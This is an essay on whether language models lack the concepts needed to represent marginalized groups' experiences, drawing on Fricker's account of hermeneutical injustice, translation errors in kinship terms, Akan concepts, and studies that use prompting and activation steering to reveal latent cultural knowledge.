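# Do Language Models Lack the Concepts Needed to Represent Marginalized Experiences?

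## Background on language models, concepts and hermeneutical injustice

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting how existing text continues. English and a few other languages provide most of that text, and within those languages some groups write, publish and get quoted far more than others. This raises the question of whether a model can express the experiences and norms of less represented groups or lacks the concepts to do so. Philosophers were asking a similar question about people before chatbots existed, and the debate over models takes much of its vocabulary from them. The central term is hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means having to do with interpretation), which the philosopher Miranda Fricker set out in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. It is the wrong that people suffer when unequal power leaves them without shared concepts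 for understanding or communicating their own experience.

### The case of Carmita Wood

Fricker's best-known example is the real case of Carmita Wood, which *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) describes in some detail. Wood started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966, and five years later became the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant. The job put her in regular contact with a professor who brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made sexual gestures where she could see them. She developed chronic pain in her arm from the stress, applied unsuccessfully for a transfer, and quit in 1974.

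She then claimed unemployment benefits. When an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal. The department rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 Wood went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who ran a feminist consciousness-raising group, where women looked for what their experiences had in common. Every member had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, needed a name for it to advertise the meeting, and chose "sexual harassment". Clanchy (2026) notes in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* that the name came too late to get Wood her benefits.

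For Fricker, Wood suffered a second wrong on top of the professor's conduct, and two conditions make it a hermeneutical injustice.

One is a gap in the shared hermeneutical resources, meaning the words, concepts and stories a community uses to interpret experience. *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* (2025) observes that it is often unclear what counts as such a resource and why. Wood could have told the official that the professor flirted too much or made her uncomfortable, but those concepts fitted badly. Clanchy, following the philosopher Rachel Fraser, explains how well a concept fits by the inferences a hearer is likely to draw from it. An official who heard that the professor had made Wood uncomfortable would probably not have concluded that he had seriously wronged her, but one who knew the concept of sexual harassment easily might have if told that he had sexually harassed her.

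The other condition is unequal power over how shared concepts get made. Fricker points to journalism, politics, academia and law as places where a society produces its common meanings, and women in the early 1970s had little say in any of them. She calls this hermeneutical marginalization. Without it, a gap in shared concepts is bad luck, as when a patient struggles to explain a disease that no doctor has yet described, but not because anyone was excluded. In *Hermeneutic Injustices*, Luis Oliveira treats general inequality of power as the ultimate cause and exclusion from meaning-making as the proximate one, and holds that a society could in principle have the inequality without the exclusion.

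Others noticed this before Fricker. Clanchy's 2023 thesis points back to Anna Julia Cooper, who in 1892 traced inaccurate accounts of Black women's condition to the dominance of white men in intellectual life, and to Betty Friedan, who in 1963 wrote of a "problem that has no name". Fricker added a general account in which the cause is structural, a feature that carries over directly to machines. In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), she stresses that a hearer may earnestly try to understand and still fail, so the injustice tends to persist whatever individuals do. If she is right about people, the good intentions of a model's developers give little assurance either.

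### Who already has the concept

Fricker's 2007 account often reads as though nobody had the missing concept. The main amendment to her theory came from several philosophers who replied that marginalized groups often understand their own situation well, and that it is the people they have to deal with who lack the concept.

José Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, argues that it makes no sense to call an experience unintelligible without saying to whom. Gay people had ways of signaling to one another that they were oppressed long before anyone coined "homophobia", and before the term "domestic violence" was available, women with violent partners were struggling to express, in fragments, what was happening to them. For Medina, the label comes late in such a history. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, introduced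 the term "wilful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge the interpretive tools that marginalized people have built from their own experience. Kristie Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, called the resulting wrong contributory injustice. According to Clanchy, a victim of contributory injustice belongs to a group that already has adequate concepts, but is not understood because the hearer will not learn those concepts or will not use them as the group does.

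Fricker (2016) replied in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* that her theory had allowed for such cases from the start. She describes a continuum. At one end is Wood, whom Fricker takes to have been confused about her own experience. At the other is Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, an educated white man who knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him and could explain this to almost anyone but the police, who have no category for it. In between are whole communities with their own concepts, such as the children of Caribbean immigrants to postwar Britain. White Britons discussed the newcomers in terms of acceptance or rejection. The immigrants and their children already considered themselves British citizens, so they did not see either as Britain's to give. For a long time, white Britons were barely aware of the idea of a Black British citizen.

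The two sides now agree on most of the cases and differ mainly over blame. Fricker holds that a hearer who doesn't understand is normally not at fault, while Pohlhaus and Dotson focus on hearers who refuse to understand. A model cannot refuse in Pohlhaus's sense, but the people who select its training text and grade its answers can.

Outsiders can also have a concept that the person concerned lacks. In *Children and Marginalization*, Gary Bartlett (2022) discusses abused children, whose social workers may have a far better concept of abuse than the children do. But Bartlett doubts that the professionals have every relevant concept, since official definitions tend to leave out the fear, shame and betrayal that victims know firsthand. This is relevant to any system that learns about a group largely from what professionals have written about it.

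### From communities to training text

Fricker's shared stock of concepts contains only those that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. A language model's training text can also include concepts from narrower sources, such as law journals, trade manuals, fan fiction, or a forum where a few hundred people worked out a word for their situation. So it may contain many more concepts than were available to the official who interviewed Wood. But the amount of text matters a lot in training, and the groups that contribute most to the shared stock also tend to write most of the text.

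Some concepts also stay out of public writing even though people have them. Oliveira argues that a concept spreads in proportion to how many other groups stand to benefit from it, so a concept that serves only one group tends to stay near that group even if nobody suppresses it. A group may also choose not to discuss a subject publicly. Medina cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins on Black women in the United States who kept discussion of rape and sexual violence within trusted circles, partly because they distrusted outsiders and partly to avoid feeding racist beliefs about Black men. In a corpus of published text, this silence would look the same as a lack of concepts.

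A concept can be in daily use in a community but rare in training text and absent from a model's answers. Each of these facts needs its own evidence. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the gap began in the community, the training text or the model.

The effect of a missing concept also depends on what the model is used for. A model that screened benefit claims would have the role of the Department of Labor official, and a missing concept would cost the claimant money. A model that helps someone put an experience into words is closer to Farley's group, and it would fail by offering only the ill-fitting concepts the person already had.

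### How a model learns words

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from web pages, books and computer code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The program repeats this for trillions of predictions.

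If a model learns a concept, it does so because representing that concept internally helps it predict the surrounding words. The training procedure does not target concepts themselves. A concept that appears in only four hundred documents improves very few predictions compared with one that appears in millions, so the pressure to learn it is weak, although related concepts may supply some of what the model needs.

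After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers, choose the better of two answers, or write principles that another model uses to compare answers. Developers then adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. These methods all build in someone's view of what a good answer sounds like. Post-training may make the model unlikely to use a way of speaking it picked up in pretraining without erasing most of what it learned about that way of speaking.

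The model predicts tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, which are often fragments of words. Before training, developers build a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list. They usually compile this list by joining characters that often occur together in a sample of text. A common English word generally gets its own token, but a word from a language that is rare in the sample is split into several, sometimes into single characters. This raises that language's fertility, its average number of tokens per word.

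### Missing words and missing concepts

People can have a concept without having a single word for it. A language has a lexical gap when it lacks a single word for a concept that another language names with one word. For example, German has an everyday word, *übermorgen*, for the day after tomorrow. Modern English has a lexical gap there, but English speakers easily make plans for that day using the phrase "the day after tomorrow". A list of words that English lacks is therefore weak evidence about what English speakers, or a model trained on English, can think about or describe.

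People can also use a term without fully grasping the concept. Oliveira notes that some scientific terms circulate widely among people who do not use them well. A model trained to reproduce text might be especially prone to this, using a term in the right places without drawing the inferences that give the term its point. How much a speaker or system must be able to do to have a concept is contested.

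Wood's own case does not fit neatly on either side of this line. Fricker says that Wood could not make proper sense of the harassment even to herself. Clanchy's thesis reports that several commentators doubt this, because they find it hard to reconcile with her decision to seek out a feminist consciousness-raising group. The University of Bristol's *Woman Alone*, an abstract for a seminar on an article that Wood herself published in 1975, likewise presents her as looking for help mainly in proving that she had left for good reason. The doubters are more convincing, since her actions suggest she knew that she had been wronged. On that reading, Wood had at least a rough concept but lacked a version that the official would recognize and act on. The remedy also suggests this, since the group joined two words already in the dictionary and then got other people to treat what the phrase described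 as a serious wrong.

### Three answers about models

In discussions of language models, "marginalized" covers two kinds of people. Some speak a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text available for training. Hausa is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers. Others belong to groups within a well-represented language, such as autistic people or trans people writing in English. Models may represent these two groups poorly for different reasons. A Hausa speaker can live among a majority who share all her concepts, but little of what they say reaches the training corpus. There is plenty of English text about autism, but parents and clinicians may have written much of it. Many people are in both positions.

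Three answers compete to explain what happens when a model fails such people:

1. The concepts are missing, because the model learned from too little text that used them.
2. The concepts are present, but ordinary prompts and post-training do not draw them out.
3. Dominant concepts displace them, so that a more common concept takes over the answer even where the model has a better one.

Suppose a model had taken the official's place and read a full account of what the professor did. If it lacked the concept of sexual harassment, rephrasing the question would not help it recognize the conduct as a serious wrong of that kind. If it had the concept but had not applied it, a follow-up question about whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern in workplaces might be enough to make it do so. In a case of displacement, the model would instead reply fluently about flirting and friction between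 colleagues. Medina describes human hearers making the same substitution when they take a woman's complaint of harassment for an overreaction to "harmless flirting". The philosopher Arianna Falbo has argued that concepts that distort in this way can produce hermeneutical injustice even where the right concept exists.

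## The case that models lack the concepts

Helm, Bella, Koch and Giunchiglia (2024) defend a strong form of the view that models lack the concepts. In *Diversity and Language Technology*, they argue that language technology has a "language modeling bias", meaning that its design makes it handle content less accurately in some languages than in others, so that speakers of a badly served language have to simplify or adapt what they express to fit a well-served one. They apply the term to translation systems, dictionaries and lexical databases as well as to language models.

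They deliberately leave out the familiar complaints that many languages have too little text to train on and that the existing text is full of stereotypes, because they think people who blame the data will simply collect more of it for the same systems. They borrow the anthropologist Anna Tsing's distinction between diversity that makes a system change and diversity that a system can absorb as it is, and they place most efforts to add languages to existing models in the second group. Their remedy is lexicons that speakers help to build. Their claim is bolder than the usual one about scarce text because, if they are right, a model trained on ten times as much Swahili might still be unable to express some of what Swahili speakers mean.

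Much of their evidence is about words for relatives, which differ a lot between languages. In South India, they note, a speaker may have to choose among sixteen words for a cousin, and choosing correctly is basic politeness. They also cite the Māori word *teina*, which means a man's younger brother or a woman's younger sister, according to Te Aka Māori Dictionary. But they gloss it as "elder brother" when a man says it and "elder sister" when a woman does. The dictionary gives *tuakana* as the word for the elder one. Their general point still holds, because English has no single word for either. But the mistake also shows that people who have the concept of an elder brother can attach the wrong word to it, which matters for their main example.

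### A younger elder brother

That example comes from Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*. On 20 December 2021 they used Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages. The Hungarian version used *a bátyám*, "my elder brother", so it meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me". The Japanese, Korean and Mongolian versions had the same mistake, and the Korean one also implied that the speaker was male. Only the Russian version was right, because Russian has an ordinary word for a brother of any age.

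Hungarian has such a word too, *fiútestvér*, but people rarely use it. According to Helm and colleagues, the error arose because the system produced a word that was common in its training text, whether or not it suited the sentence.

This error does not appear to come from a missing concept. The system used the Hungarian word for "younger" correctly later in the same sentence, so it had the information it needed to choose the right noun but did not use it. Khishigsuren and colleagues note that a human translator, or a sophisticated program, could have worked out the right word from the context. The lexical gap is also the reverse of one that would support the argument, since the concept without an everyday Hungarian word is the English one, a brother of unspecified age. The output did include the distinction that Hungarian speakers make, but applied it wrongly.

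The same researchers also translated fifty sentences containing kinship terms and measured how far each translated term was from the original meaning. They counted steps in a hierarchy of concepts, so mistaking a younger brother for an elder one scores 2 (one step up to "brother" and one down). In Japanese, the average error was 1.06 for terms with a lexical gap and 0.38 over all the sentences. In Mongolian, the figures were 1.33 and 1.12. If each gap was in a separate sentence, the sentences without gaps averaged about 0.14 in Japanese but about 1.05 in Mongolian. Lexical gaps could therefore explain most of the error in Japanese, while the Mongolian translations were poor even without them. A likely reason is that the system had much less Mongolian to learn from, a kind of cause that Helm and colleagues set aside.

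Translation into English is a better test of whether a less represented language's distinctions survive. Farsi calls a father's brother *amoo* and a mother's brother *daei*. Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024), in *Zero-Shot vs. Translation-Based Cross-Lingual Transfer*, wrote short Farsi passages that named one uncle of each kind, then asked for one uncle's name. Google Translate tended to turn both words into "uncle", which made the question impossible to answer. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, answered 39 percent of these translated questions correctly, not much better than guessing among the three options. It scored 99 percent on English versions that kept "paternal uncle" and "maternal uncle", and 79 percent on the original Farsi.

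These scores show that translation lost the distinction and that an English phrase could preserve it. They do not prove that GPT-3.5 understood Farsi kinship, since it could have answered correctly by matching the word in the question to the same word in the passage.

Ebrahimi and von der Wense asked eleven fluent speakers of Farsi and English to translate some of these passages and told them only to preserve the meaning. Four kept writing plain "uncle" even where a passage mentioned both kinds. Surely none of them lacked the concept of a mother's brother. Since fluent speakers can drop a distinction they know well, a model's failure to preserve it doesn't by itself show that the model never had the concept.

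The brother sentence is also old, and nobody appears to have published a retest of it on a current language model, though *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) found that models choose the right kinship term from a list far more often than they produce it. Newer systems seem to handle cultural vocabulary differently. *The Challenge of Translating Culture-Specific Items* (2025) compared translation systems and language models with human translators, and found that Google's language model Gemini came closest to the human strategies while Google Translate had significant limitations.

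Helm and colleagues could reply that a bad choice of word is exactly what they mean, since engineers designed the system to choose by frequency and gave it no record of which languages lack which words. That is fair, but it also means their claim can be tested in an afternoon. Developers of general language models have mostly added data and computing power, and have not rebuilt their systems around lexical gaps. If a current model gets the brother sentence right, more data and computing power were enough to fix the error, and the claim about design loses its best-known example.

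### Rice in a database of English meanings

Their argument works much better for lexical databases, which are large reference works that connect words in different languages by meaning and that other programs use as dictionaries. Several of these databases take their roughly one hundred thousand meanings from Princeton WordNet, a database of English, so a word in any other language has to go under one of those meanings.

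Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice. English has just "rice", so a database built on English meanings groups all these words together. A program that translates the Swahili word for cooked rice into Japanese through this English meaning gets several words, including those for raw rice and uncooked brown rice. It has no way to select the correct one, even though both Swahili and Japanese make the distinction.

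Here the concept really is missing. The database has no place for it, so no query can retrieve it. Translation systems that use English as a bridge between two other languages have the same problem. In an example from Helm and colleagues, such a system translates a French sentence about a female cousin into Italian using the word for a male cousin. French and Italian both mark the cousin's sex, but English does not, so the information is lost in the English step and a better Italian model could not reliably recover it.

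A language model represents each word in context as a long series of numbers, rather than choosing from a fixed list of meanings like this one. Training can adjust those numbers to fit however people use the word. A model could still learn to treat a Korean word as a rough copy of the nearest English one, which would repeat the rice problem, but researchers can check for this.

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied emotion adjectives in Korean and English, comparing those that have a single-word translation in the other language with those that do not. They took the numbers that several bilingual models assigned to each adjective and measured how similar they were to those of its nearest neighbor in the other language. They repeated the comparison in 4,000 variations for each direction of translation, changing the model,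 the layer and the way they processed the numbers. Adjectives without a single-word translation were less similar to their nearest neighbor in 94 percent of the variations from Korean to English and 97 percent from English to Korean.

So these models had not simply mapped the untranslatable Korean words onto English ones. This doesn't show that they represented the meanings correctly. There were only 19 such words, and if they are also rarer, their rarity might explain part of the distance. The models were also trained on only Korean and English, so Korean was hardly marginal in their training. Jung and colleagues cite other work in which models trained mainly on English responded poorly to situations involving Korean emotion words with no English equivalent.

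Helm and colleagues have some evidence about the design of language models, but it concerns grammar. They cite an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind most current models, predicted words better in some word orders than in others. A language's word order might therefore make it harder for a model to learn, and they think such effects add up. The experiment does not show that speakers of the language have any concept the model lacks.

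### Learning without living

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) introduces the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where generative AI "lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand human experiences" and so erases or misportrays marginalized groups. People can repair gaps in their shared concepts through dialogue, education and cultural exchange. Kay and colleagues doubt that this would work for models, which lack the bodily and cultural knowledge people gain from living, a lack they attribute to "the inherent limitations of current technology". They add that the problem is easy to miss because omissions are harder to point to than insults, and because developers' safety checks and the people who rate a model's answers may reflect the dominant outlook.

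Kay and colleagues give the example of pictures made with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions. In March 2023 a blogger wrote about a slideshow of these pictures, in which a time traveler takes group selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors beam at the camera, and in one picture Spanish conquistadors smile next to Aztec warriors. The blogger thought these people had been given a modern American smile, though their own customs about showing emotion were quite different. Kay and colleagues agree, and think the pictures show a lack of awareness of cultural difference and historical violence, and perhaps even of what a smile feels like.

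The pictures are certainly wrong about history, but the request was anachronistic too, since nobody took selfies in the sixteenth century. The program must have learned what a group selfie looks like from modern photographs, in which people usually grin, and it was asked for that kind of picture. Testing whether it could represent a Japanese warrior differently would require asking for a formal portrait and checking whether he still grinned. Kay and colleagues report no such comparison, so the case fits a common image crowding out a less common one at least as well as it fits the program lacking the concept.

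It also involves an image generator, which learns to match pictures with captions. A language model learns from text, and people have written a good deal, including the blog post, about how smiling differs between cultures. A language model might have learned all of that and still write a cheerful scene between Cortés and the Aztecs, but one could then ask it what was wrong with the scene, which isn't possible with the slideshow.

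"Inherent" and "current" also describe different kinds of limitation. A limitation of current technology may disappear with the next model, and models have improved enormously since early 2023. A limitation that comes from having no body or upbringing would remain. If Kay and colleagues mean the second kind, one objection is that people often have concepts of things they have not lived through. The social workers in Bartlett's discussion of child abuse need not have suffered it themselves, though they may miss some of what it is like. Another is that a language model has lived neither as a prosperous American nor as an Akan farmer, so if lived experience were the whole problem, models would be equally ignorant about everyone.

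Kay and colleagues could answer that enough text makes up for the missing experience, and that prosperous Americans have written down far more of their lives than most people. This explanation seems right to me, but it attributes the difference to the supply of text, which can change, rather than to the nature of the technology. Kay and colleagues leave room for this when they propose using models to generate new hermeneutical resources.

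### Concepts that a model can define but does not use

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, puts the idea of generative hermeneutical ignorance more strongly. On his reading, a marginalized group's ways of making sense of things are absent from an AI system, so the system cannot reproduce them. He also describes a further wrong, generative hermeneutical erasure, in which AI systems suppress differences between people's concepts and so erode the concepts that a community used to rely on. He expects this mainly where a system built in one culture is widely used in another, especially as a tutor or a source of information.

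He works this out with four concepts of the Akan people of Ghana:

- *Okra* is what gives life to the body.
- *Sunsum* is an activating principle in a person.
- *Mogya* is blood, understood as the social nature of a human being.
- *Ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance that children receive from their father.

On 7 July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers mentioned the matching Akan concept. He attributes this to the dominance of Western biology, Christianity and popular culture in what the model learned.

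Mollema grants that a language model can define the four words, so the strong claim about what a system cannot output fails for his own example. He says the definitions are beside the point, because he cares about whether a model uses the concepts in its explanations. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that some convictions have to stay put, like hinges, so that questions and doubts can turn on them. Someone who lives with the idea of *ntoro* relies on it when asking about fathers and children. On this view, a model that brings up *ntoro* only when asked for a definition can define the concept but does not use it to explain anything.

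This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks a correct definition settles the matter, but his test does not establish much. He asked four general questions without indicating that the person asking was Akan or wanted an Akan answer. He also says ChatGPT need not answer along Akan lines by default, so it is unclear why its failure to do so should count against it. A better test would describe a dispute between a father and son in an Akan family, without using any of the four words, and check whether the model brought in *ntoro* and drew the right conclusions from it. Asking in Twi, the main Akan language, would also help. If the model still failed, that would be much better evidence for his view.

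Mollema's other case fits this argument less well. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, it replied that it could not answer. This is suppression, as Mollema says, and it may well keep users from learning about Ai. But a system that declines to discuss a particular man has presumably identified his name as one to avoid, so the case does not support the idea that the model never had the knowledge.

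Mollema's claim about erasure is a prediction about people. He writes that Akan ways of understanding life *may* be suppressed and erased as Ghanaians come to depend on these systems. He gives no evidence that any Ghanaian user has stopped thinking in terms of *okra* or *ntoro*, though a few years of chatbot use is a short time for such evidence to appear. He considers the objection that cultures share many concepts, and answers that models keep repeating the shared ones because they are statistically dominant, while the rare ones disappear from view. That could happen, but a model could displace rare concepts with common ones in this way even if it had all four concepts.

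### Concepts that never reached print

Scholars have described the sibling words, the kinds of rice and the Akan ideas in English, so a model has probably been trained on explanations of them, which weakens all three as examples. Helm and colleagues even claim that AI cannot capture the knowledge embedded in languages "no matter how technically sophisticated" it is. One of their examples is that Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise, so seven in the morning is the first hour of the day. But that rule fits in a sentence, and a model that had never been trained on it could apply it as soon as it was told.

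The view that models lack the concepts is far more plausible, and very likely correct, for concepts that people use only in speech. A fishing community may have a precise idea of an obligation between crew members that no visitor has written about. The trusted circles that Medina describes, in which Black women discussed sexual violence, may have developed ideas that they never meant to publish. A model might piece together such a concept from related ones, or pick it up during a conversation if someone explained it, but it cannot learn the concept from training text that doesn't contain it. Examples are nearly impossible to give, because publishing one would add it to the next model's training text.

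## The case that the concepts are present but not drawn out

People have written about most of the concepts in this debate, so a model may have learned them even if it leaves them out of its answers. In that case the remedy is better elicitation, which can be as simple as asking a more specific question. If the knowledge is missing, developers need new training text, and for many communities that means paying people to write or record it. Anyone who confuses the two problems could spend years on the wrong remedy.

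Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 simple facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and checking whether it could supply what came next. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model had to answer both where the band Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

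GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Models built to reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had missed without reasoning. Obscure facts were mostly stored but hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the obscure ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

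Wikipedia is an easy case, though, because developers probably favor it as training text, and even its least visited pages cover things that someone thought worth an article. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 tested, with 1 billion parameters, had still failed to store 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion.

### Naming the country

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. When Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". So the model had learned the fact about Japan, but asking in Japanese was not enough to bring it out. Their paper, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

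They measured it with questions that had one American answer and one local answer, such as whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is whiskey or rakı. They asked each question in English after the sentence "I live in Turkey", then in Turkish without naming a country, and compared the scores. They did the same for French, Russian and Bengali. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps, such as 22 points for Gemma 2 27B compared with 35 for Gemma 2 9B. Even a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", made the gap much smaller.

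Part of this gap has little to do with culture. Some questions asked whether the user was more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul, for example, and "I live in Turkey" reveals the answer. On those, Gemma 2 9B scored 43 percent without a named country and 100 percent with one. On questions about customs from an existing test called CulturalBench, it scored 75 percent without a named country and 86 percent with one. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions without context, which seems sensible, since someone who writes in Bengali may live in Kolkata rather than Bangladesh.

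The 11 points on customs are still good evidence of latent knowledge. The sentence "I live in Turkey" contains no information about Turkish customs, so if adding it improves the answers, the model must have learned the customs already.

### Steering with one vector

Veselovsky and colleagues had several models write stories, recipes and letters, and found that naming a country in the prompt made a model's answers more alike and more stereotypical. So they tried steering, which changes the model's internal state without changing the prompt.

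A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations for questions that included "I live in Turkey" and for the same questions without it. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector for Turkey. They added this vector, usually at double strength, to the activations at one fairly late layer of Gemma 2 9B while the model wrote its answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is unclear why this works.

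Steering achieved part of what naming the country did. On questions about Turkey, the model gave the local answer 56 percent of the time with no help, 70 percent with steering and 91 percent when the prompt named Turkey. Steering might only have made the model avoid the American option, so a repeat of the test used five options from five countries. Steering raised the score for Bangladesh from 42 to 72 percent, but the score for France only from 23 to 31. On CulturalBench, steering added only two or three points.

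A vector computed only from questions about first names worked about as well on the other questions as one computed from all the questions. This suggests that the vector mainly indicates which country is relevant and that the model supplies the details. GPT-4o judged the steered free-form texts more faithful to the culture than the explicitly prompted ones in four of the five languages. It also judged them less stereotypical in four of the five.

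Some of the samples are less impressive. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for a traditional dance and steered the model toward Turkey, it described the dabke, which it correctly placed in the Levant. When they steered it toward Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Both times, the steering vector moved the output to roughly the right part of the world but the wrong country. Asking the model directly about dances in Bangladesh would show whether it had learned any.

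### From web sentences to a cultural vector

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models give weak answers about a culture because they lack the knowledge or because it isn't drawn out. They built their steering vectors from sentences about each country instead of from prompts that name the country.

Many of the sentences came from CANDLE, which Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022) describe in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*. CANDLE is a collection of general statements about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions that a program extracted from English web pages. Khanuja and colleagues kept the 22 countries with at least 500 statements and sampled 100 for each. They had GPT-4.1 write another 100 per country about less familiar customs, without naming the country, and used a second model to check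 them. This left 4,334 sentences.

The next step was to find out what in the model responds to these sentences. A single activation is hard to interpret because it is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite the list of activations as a much larger set of features, and then to rebuild the original list from them. The training allows only a few features to be active at a time, so each one tends to correspond to a recognizable theme. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to olives and olive oil and is unusually active in sentences about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

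For every sentence, Khanuja and colleagues recorded the highest value that each feature reached. They then ranked the features by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's value tells you about the country:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

Here *a* is a value of the feature, *c* is a country, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. If a feature behaves the same way for every country, P(a, c) equals P(a) P(c), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. They kept the highest-ranked features that together accounted for a tenth of all the mutual information.

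Averaging the kept features over all the sentences about one country gives that country's prototype. To steer toward Thailand, they subtracted the average prototype of the other 21 countries from Thailand's, and used the autoencoder to convert the difference back into ordinary activations. The result is the steering vector **v**. While the model writes, they add it to the current activations **h**:

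**h′** = **h** + α**v**

The number α sets the strength. In the main version they did this at every layer.

An invented example with three countries shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are only three features, for olive oil, lemongrass and weather. The weather feature behaves the same way for every country, so it drops out. The prototypes, with olive oil first and lemongrass second, are (6, 0) for Greece, (2, 1) for Canada and (1, 5) for Thailand. Greece and Canada average (4, 0.5). Subtracting that average from Thailand's prototype leaves (−3, 4.5), meaning less olive oil and more lemongrass.

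Suppose the model has just two activations per token, and the autoencoder converts one unit of olive oil into (1, 0) and one unit of lemongrass into (1, 2). Then **v** = −3 × (1, 0) + 4.5 × (1, 2) = (1.5, 9). If **h** is (2, 1) and α is 0.5, the steered activations are (2, 1) + 0.5 × (1.5, 9) = (2.75, 5.5).

### Results by country

Khanuja and colleagues first checked whether the model's activations differed by country. They removed the country names from the sentences and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only the activations, to predict the country. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2 out of 100, compared with 4.5 for guessing. Macro-F1 penalizes both missed and false identifications and weights every country equally. A perfect score was impossible because some sentences, such as one saying that tea is popular, fit several countries.

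They then gave the models creative prompts that named no country, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite, and found the prototype closest to each response. For Gemma 2 9B, the closest prototype was the United States for 33.1 percent of the responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9 percent. The method assigns every response to one of the 22 countries, even a story with no cultural content. When the prompts included "I am from" and the name of a country, the U.S. and U.K. shares fell to 19.8 and 15.5 percent.

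In the main test, two language models judged pairs of texts, and a text won only if both preferred it. Steering without a named country beat the "I am from" prompt on faithfulness to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and lost in 24 percent. On rarity, or how little known the cultural details were, it won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. Combining steering with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55 percent of comparisons on faithfulness and 59 percent on rarity. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models do not necessarily lack knowledge of less common cultural details, though this varies between cultures.

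It varied a lot. In 25 comparisons per country on faithfulness, the results for steering were:

| Country | Steering alone against the prompt (wins/ties/losses) | Steering plus the prompt against the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19/3/3 | |
| Greece | 16/6/3 | |
| United States | 10/9/6 | |
| Russia | 10/5/10 | 11/6/8 |
| Israel | 5/10/10 | 9/10/6 |
| Egypt | 5/9/11 | 13/7/5 |

The many ties for the United States are easy to explain, since the model was already writing American text. The result for Egypt is harder to explain. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that Egypt's vector contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country, so the model also needs the name. One possible reason is that a feature they list as distinctive of Egypt, with a label about Islam, is also listed as distinctive of Turkey. A vector that relied on this feature might not separate the two countries.

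Russia's distinctive features are mostly about sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy are largely about food and culture. English text about Russia is not scarce, so the problem here seems to be what people write about it.

### What steering can show about latent knowledge

When Khanuja and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B toward Thailand and told it that the user was Thai, it described a sunset with the smell of lemongrass and galangal. A steering vector contains no words, so the model must have learned those words in training. This is the best argument in their results for latent knowledge.

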